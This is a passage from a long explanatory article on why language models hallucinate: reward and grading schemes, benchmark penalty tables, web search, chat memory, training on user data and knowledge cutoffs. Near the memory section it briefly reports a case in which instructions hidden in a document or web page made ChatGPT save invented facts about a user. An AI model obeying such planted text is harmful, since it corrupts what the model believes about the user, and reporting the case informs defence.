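The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if the researchers stopped training early, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If they kept training until it had learned the unknown facts too, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could have answered from its existing knowledge. The increase in mistakes was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as showing that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination at first and raise it later.

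The study tested only one model, from 2023, on short factual questions, but follow-up results are consistent with its findings. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, whether those are specific answers, which lead it to make up answers of its own, or admissions of ignorance. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that post-training connects existing signals of unfamiliarity to a refusal.

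Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, according to its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It generated questions from passages in the pretraining data, sampled the model's answers and checked them against the passages. Where the model kept giving informative but wrong answers, Meta trained it to decline to answer. The aim at this stage was for the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add facts.

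### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts, so it doesn't need a written answer to imitate. In a common version, the model attempts the same question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above their average more probable and those below it less probable.

Suppose a model attempts a hard question ten times. It says "I don't know" five times, gives a wrong answer four times and gives the right answer once. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.1. Training then favours the right answer and discourages each "I don't know" as much as each wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average is −0.3. "I don't know" still scores 0, which is now above average, so training makes it more probable.

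In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems written to lack the information needed to solve them. After standard reinforcement learning, models declined to answer these problems more than 80% less often. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop and reduced accuracy on ordinary problems only slightly.

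*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the second kind of reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four tests of factual knowledge. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce guessing. But if the penalty for errors is too large, a model can score best by declining to answer almost every question.

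Hallucination rates rose in some early reasoning models, which developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. That doesn't explain why training produced this pattern.

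### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives post-training because developers judge their models by tests that reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing is always at least slightly better than abstaining. Their proof covers any test that gives abstentions zero, as long as some answer might be right.

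The usual remedy, which some school examinations have used for decades, is to deduct points for errors. If each error costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

An abstention still earns zero, so a guess pays only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets the penalty to

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint has a misprint that gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) If the chatbot that gave 3 March as the chemist's birthday in three of ten replies has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.3 points under ordinary grading, −0.4 with a penalty of 1 and −1.8 with a penalty of 3. Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If an abstention scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more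 than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, as a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations scores 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, gives the same score to a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty.

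Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This calibration score doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues report results that OpenAI published for two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

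Their scores per 100 questions change as follows when errors carry a penalty:

| Penalty per error | Confidence at which a guess pays | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −212 | −651 |

The ranking reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04, so anyone who thinks an error is even slightly worse than no answer should prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini. But both models score below zero at a penalty of 1, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted.

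This comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither model was told about the penalties. A student who is told that each mistake loses nine marks will leave more questions blank. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question.

They ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini through SimpleQA again. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got only 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When they told both models that only right answers counted and asked for their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. For every 100 questions, it answered about 62 more than before, which added roughly six right answers and 56 wrong ones. Abstaining on those questions was therefore the better choice for almost any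 purpose except a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

### An experiment with stated penalties

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper tested whether open rubrics would make developers more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

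The published scores imply these results when the questions stated no scoring rule:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two-thirds of each model's errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

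The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 worded as the equivalent credit for abstaining. Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

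At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though their instructions gave the score for abstaining. They changed how often they abstained, but not enough. To follow such an instruction, a model needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and preference training can damage that estimate.

The result at a penalty of zero is weaker support for open rubrics than it appears. Abstaining can't raise the score at that penalty, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picked the better of two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, but the consistency check was the method that had lowered accuracy under ordinary grading. Comparing the two scores therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't show that the consistency check had become harmless. The results at the other penalties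 don't have this problem.

### Whether benchmarks shape the models

The grading argument depends on developers responding to test scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores when they choose data, network designs and training methods. This is plausible, especially since reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong marking as the tests. But their experiment shows only which methods a scoring rule would favour, not that a developer ever rejected a more honest model because it ranked lower on a leaderboard.

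OpenAI concedes in its summary of the preprint that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Base models already guess about rare facts before they are evaluated, and human raters may prefer an answer over an admission of ignorance. Grading therefore better explains why models keep guessing than why they start.

The evidence since the preprint appeared in September 2025 is mixed. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each error (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Since October 2026, the benchmark has made up 15% of the company's headline index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If developers respond to headline scores, they now have a reason to make their models abstain more.

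The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to get right. That share fell to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and to 15% for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher place on the index partly to this reduction.

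OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by contrast, had a rate of 86% in April 2026, seven months after the company's researchers published the argument against rewarding guesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also guessed more than the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the share of all questions it got wrong rose by about the same amount, from 22% to 24%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the two changes cancelled out in its net score. With a penalty of 3, the newer model would have scored lower than the older one.

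### What abstaining costs

When a model abstains, it withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check removed about 32 wrong answers and about 13 right ones per 100 questions for Grok 4, and 30 wrong and seven right for GPT-5. A doctor looking up a dose would accept losing that many right answers in either case. Someone trying to remember the name of a film might not, because a wrong suggestion does little harm and is easy to reject.

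In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, September 2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the commercial version of this objection, arguing that users would soon abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to perhaps 30% of their questions. The 30% is a supposition, not a measurement of user behaviour. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which is easier to justify for medical or financial work than for free consumer chat. A company that loses customers to a rival whose chatbot answers more questions has a reason to train its model to guess, even if every benchmark penalises guessing.

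Kalai and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and that the right threshold depends on the case. One fixed penalty therefore can't suit every case. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift is more harmful than an invented expansion of an acronym, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

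A model can also say "probably 1931, but I'm not certain" instead of answering flatly or refusing, or give the season of a birthday when it doesn't know the date. Such replies keep some of the value of a guess without presenting it as fact. Tests that sort replies into right, wrong and abstained give little credit for them, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reading a hallucination rate

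AA-Omniscience originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. They are hard, so the results don't show how often a chatbot makes mistakes in everyday use.

The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gives as

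hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how a model handles the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported the same 86% rate for GPT-5.5, along with an accuracy of 57%. The model failed to get 43% of the questions right, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, which matches 57 minus 37.

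The same conversion makes other models easier to compare:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gives only slightly more wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have nearly the same net score, 43 and 42, but Astra answers more questions, giving both more right answers and more wrong ones. Astra would lead by 13 points if wrong answers carried no penalty, while Argon would lead by about 20 if each wrong answer carried a penalty of 3.

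In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised some that were ambiguous or mistaken, so newer results aren't comparable with those in the table. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy on the new set, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which means it got about 12% of all the questions wrong. When the benchmark began in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, on an easier set.

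OpenAI's newest models still guess more than half the time when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy is below Fable 5.2's, so it must be wrong on more than 12% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%, so they are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions.

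All of these models reason before they answer, yet their hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so reasoning doesn't determine whether a model guesses. The two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA also support this, since both were reasoning models with almost the same accuracy.

A model can also have a low rate without storing many facts. The third-lowest rate on the new set, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Kalai and colleagues had argued that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some has to assess each question. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark was strongly related to size among models with public weights.

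The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. Fable 5.2's results correspond to about 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and nine others per 100 questions, for a rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had abstained on, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%. With the weights in the company's index, and assuming that the credit for not hallucinating is 100% minus this rate, the extra right answer would slightly lower the model's overall score. Neither the share of all questions answered wrongly nor the net score has this defect.

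### What web search fixes

With web search, a model can read the chemist's birthday in its context instead of recalling it from its weights. This addresses facts that were rare or absent in training, including events after training ended.

Web search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from its weights, and that a version with web search answered 90% correctly. In ordinary use, the benefit also depends on the model. For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI examined replies to typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing switched on. About 22% of o3's replies contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Both models could search, so the difference must come from better use of the results or better training. A language model checked the replies, so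 the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between them.

Some questions have no answer online. For example, a private person's birthday may not be on any public page, and a model that has learned to guess can still guess when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues give this as a reason why better search alone won't bring accuracy to 100%.

Web search can also lead a chatbot to give a false answer where it would otherwise have declined to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests ten leading chatbots with questions about false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time, corrected it 51% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, they repeated it 35% of the time, corrected it 65% of the time and never declined. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to live web search, which exposed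 the chatbots to unreliable sites, including some that propagandists had set up for chatbots to find. Some of NewsGuard's prompts are designed to elicit misinformation, so the percentages overstate the risk for a typical user.

A model that searches the web can still misreport a good source. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s March 2025 test, eight chatbots had to identify articles that they could search for on the web. Together they got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, with individual error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

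For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Newer assistants have since replaced the ones tested, and news is a hard case because the facts change daily.

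Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, from December 2025, tests some of these abilities separately. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory and 83.8% on questions that required search. It scored 69.0% when it had to write a longer answer based only on a document in the prompt, so having the right text in the context doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that answering from a document is harder than answering from memory.

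Some newer tests penalise this kind of error heavily. In a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis built with the company Harvey, graders compare each document a model produces with the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is stricter than a penalty for each error, and a model can score better by leaving out a claim it can't support.

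### Errors on easy questions

Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score on FACTS was 46.1%, on questions about images. A more recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026), shows how much of the remaining error can come from perception. It has 544 questions that people find easy, and the researchers developed them from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

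Missing facts don't explain such errors. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, the picture already contains the answer, and neither more stored facts nor a web search will correct the count. Reasoning doesn't help much either if it starts from a wrong description of the picture. The 73% applies to a set of questions chosen because models had failed on similar ones, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots in general. But a model can misread a date on a photographed gravestone for reasons unrelated to how often the date appeared in its training text.

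## What a model remembers within and between conversations

When a chatbot finds a chemist's birthday on the web, the date enters the context, but the model's weights don't change. If a thousand people ask for the same date, the software has to search a thousand times or store the result outside the model. Anything a user says also enters the context without changing the weights, so it has to be repeated in a later conversation or stored outside the model.

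### Two turns of a chat

Suppose a user writes, "My sister lives in Oslo. What should I bring her from Lisbon?" The chat software places this message after a 3,000-token system prompt, and the model recommends a tin of sardines. The user then asks, "Can I take it in my hand luggage?"

The model needs the first exchange to determine what "it" refers to, but the network retains nothing from that exchange. The software therefore sends the whole transcript again, from the system prompt to the new question, including the model's own reply about sardines. If the user changes "Oslo" to "Rome", the software sends the edited transcript, and the model has no trace of Oslo. A developer could switch to a different model between the two turns, and the second model would continue as if it had recommended the sardines.

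Processing the full transcript each turn would be wasteful. If a conversation starts with 3,000 tokens and every turn adds 200, the context reaches 13,000 tokens after 50 turns, but the model would have processed 405,000 tokens in total. Servers avoid most of this work with a cache. For each token, the attention layers of a transformer compute lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. These lists depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change them. The server can store them and do the calculation only for new tokens, which reduces the total to about 13,000.

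The server can recompute the whole cache from the transcript, so the cache gives the model no extra information. The cache is also large. For Llama 3.1 8B, it needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. Companies therefore delete caches quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's default for developers was to delete them five minutes after their last use. A user can still continue a chat the next day because the company has stored the transcript and the model can process it again.

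A new chat starts with a new transcript. It usually contains the system prompt, the date, descriptions of any tools, the user's custom instructions and, if the user has turned on a memory function, its notes. Without such notes, a model asked "What's the weather like where my sister lives?" has no way to find the city.

Gemini's settings show the difference between memory within a chat and memory between chats. If a user turns off personalisation partway through a chat, Gemini stops using past chats and connected apps, but Google notes that Gemini can still use earlier parts of the same chat.

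A chatbot's behaviour can also change from one week to the next without any change in its weights. The developer may edit the system prompt, replace a tool, alter how long the model reasons by default or try out different versions on different users. These changes don't depend on what any one user has said, though someone who notices them might reasonably think the chatbot has been learning from their conversations.

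### When the context gets long

Every model has a maximum context length. GPT-4's standard version accepted about 8,000 tokens in 2023, and by 2025 several commercial models accepted a million, or roughly 750,000 English words. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the software has to leave something out. One method, truncation, drops the oldest messages. The model may then stop following an instruction from the start of the chat, because that instruction is no longer in its input.

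Another method is to have a model summarise the older part of the conversation and continue from the summary. The summary keeps the main points but can easily omit a condition. "Don't change the billing code until Thursday" might become "The user wants changes to the billing code". The model would then be working from a false account of its instructions, even though it was following the summary correctly.

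Models also use material less reliably as the context grows, well before it is full. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues measured this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking a question about it. In one example, the sentence placed a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the model had to say which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no important words, so the model has to connect them by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

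All 13 models in the test were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Earlier tests had often used questions that repeated words from the hidden sentence, which made the sentence much easier to find.

Models also do worse when they receive information over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them to 15 models one at a time. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at the start. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction accounted for little of the drop. Models tended to attempt an answer before they had all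 the information, then rely too much on that attempt. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect with running totals, where errors already in the context led to more errors.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the practical advice still seems sensible. If a long chat has gone wrong, a user may get a better answer by starting a new one and stating everything in the first message.

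Memory functions that choose what to put back into the context are useful even when every past conversation would fit. In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) asked models questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did considerably better with the short version.

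### How memory functions work

ChatGPT got its first memory function in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. It kept a list of notes and usually needed a clear cue to add one, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which writes notes from past chats without a request from the user. The 2026 version keeps revising a broader summary as new chats come in. Claude's memory became available to all users in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University guide to the feature.

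The sister in Oslo can come up in a later chat only if that fact has been saved. ChatGPT and Claude can save a fact when the user asks or without being asked. Claude files its notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next chat. An older version, which a few organisations still use, updates a summary every 24 hours instead. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can type notes into Gemini's settings or ask it to save one during a chat. Gemini can also refer to past chats.

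The companies limit what the software may save. By default, Claude doesn't keep notes on subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow this. It never saves criminal history, immigration status, government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. These rules apply only to memory notes, so the same details can remain in the saved chat transcript.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT retrieves relevant material only when it is likely to improve the answer. Depending on the plan and region, this material may come from past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats when a user asks about them. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. A typical retrieval system turns the query and each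 stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

The software adds whatever it retrieves to the context as text. The model then processes "The user's sister lives in Oslo" much as if the user had just typed it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what equipment they need for automatic flash with their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. When memory added details of the user's camera, housing and flash units to the context, ChatGPT recommended a particular trigger. The weights were the same both times, so the better answer came entirely from those added details.

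Personal agents can draw on more sources than an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Anthropic is testing a similar product, Claude Duet, which uses and adds to the same memory as Claude's chats. Users may not notice the difference between a saved memory and an email the agent looks up, since both reach the model as text.

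Deleting a fact can take several steps because the software may have stored it in more than one place. The table shows what remains after some common actions.

| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The original source |
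| Turns off ChatGPT's memory | Past chats, which can supply new notes if the user turns memory on again |
| Deletes a chat in Claude | The memory notes that came from it |
| Pauses Claude's memory | All existing notes, which Claude stops using |
| Turns off memory for one chat in Claude | The chat itself, which Claude can still find in later searches |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI says that the summary page may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that influenced it.

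### What goes wrong with saved notes

A saved note that was true when the software wrote it can become false. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for takeaway places that are still open. ChatGPT suggests 24-hour restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning. Notes with relative dates become false even sooner, since "next Saturday" means a different day within a week. The 2026 version of dreaming is supposed to correct this by rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

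The software can also generalise too far. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT saved a note that the reporter didn't care for them. That may be right, but someone who had run out of lentils or was cooking for a guest could equally have made the same request.

Someone other than the user can plant false notes in a model's memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save invented facts about a user, including that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. The risk matters more for agents that read email, since anyone can send them a message.

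OpenAI's own tests show both progress and a good deal of remaining error. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these scores:

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 2026 system still failed on about one in six questions about facts and one in four where the passage of time mattered. The scores don't show whether the software never saved the fact, the software retrieved the wrong note, or the model failed to use the right one.

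### Training on users' chats

A company can also use chats to train a later model, which does change weights. This training is separate from memory, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the same division between personal and workspace accounts applies to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

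Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on chats from personal accounts whose users allowed it, and keep that data for up to five years. Google's 2025 terms for Gemini let it use chats to improve its services, with human reviewers reading some of them, unless the user turned off the relevant activity setting. A company that has permission to train on a chat doesn't necessarily do so.

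Even when it does, the user won't see the effect the next day, because the company has to collect and filter the data, train a model and test it before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Inside a company, the delay can be much shorter. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August 2026, started using it on 1 September and switched to a further-trained version before the proof was finished.

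A later model is unlikely to reproduce a single remark about a sister in Oslo. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to store a fact well, and companies may remove personal details before training. But in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including text that appeared in only one training document. Some of those strings were repeated many times within that document, so the model was exposed to them more than once.

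### Two disputes over unpublished research

In September 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether unpublished work they had typed into a chatbot had helped its developer make a discovery.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on equations that describe fluids. On 15 August they showed that the Euler equations can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster wrote in a public statement that they had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI then announced that its agents had proved a similar result for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth force. Buckmaster found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach.

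When he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions, OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI replied in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company had begun its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two famous problems. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), reported a firmer denial from the company, that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

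That denial doesn't cover the earlier drafts, and the pair had been working for most of the past year. De-identification also offers limited reassurance, because removing a mathematician's name from a draft leaves the mathematics in place. And unlike a single passing remark, months of drafts on one subject would repeat the same ideas many times.

OpenAI's agents could have arrived at the method in other ways. The official statement of the problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI assigned groups of agents to every version. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying approach before Buckmaster and Alpöge took it up, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its agents' result for the Euler equations involves no outside force. Even a close resemblance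 wouldn't show how the agents arrived at the method, because both groups could have built on the same published work.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's terms allowed training on the drafts. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* notes that this may depend on whether Buckmaster had an individual or an enterprise account. Outsiders can't settle the matter by examining the model's weights, which don't record where an idea came from. They would need OpenAI's training records.

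The other dispute concerns Anthropic's statement in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

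Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If this is true, the chats could not have reached the agents through the model's weights. Two groups that search the same DNA databases can also find the same thing independently.

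### The knowledge cutoff

Because a model's weights don't change while people use it, its stored knowledge stops at some point before its release. Developers call this point the knowledge cutoff. The model can get information about later events only from its context, for instance from web search results.

The cutoff is gradual. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training text covers the last months before the cutoff only thinly. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues found that Llama 2 models, whose pretraining data ran to 2022, mostly answered questions about changing facts as if it were 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models also lag behind their cutoff because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old text.

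This also explains why models misjudge the present date. The weights don't track time, so unless the system prompt gives the date, the model must estimate it from training text that is months or years old. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy forgot to turn on the search tool in Google's Gemini 3. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. After he turned on search, the model found the date and its output agreed with him.

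Models misstate their own version for a similar reason. Most of a model's pretraining text predates its name, and much of that text discusses older chatbots. Unless post-training or the system prompt supplies the right name, an older name may be the more probable continuation.

### Models that change their weights in use

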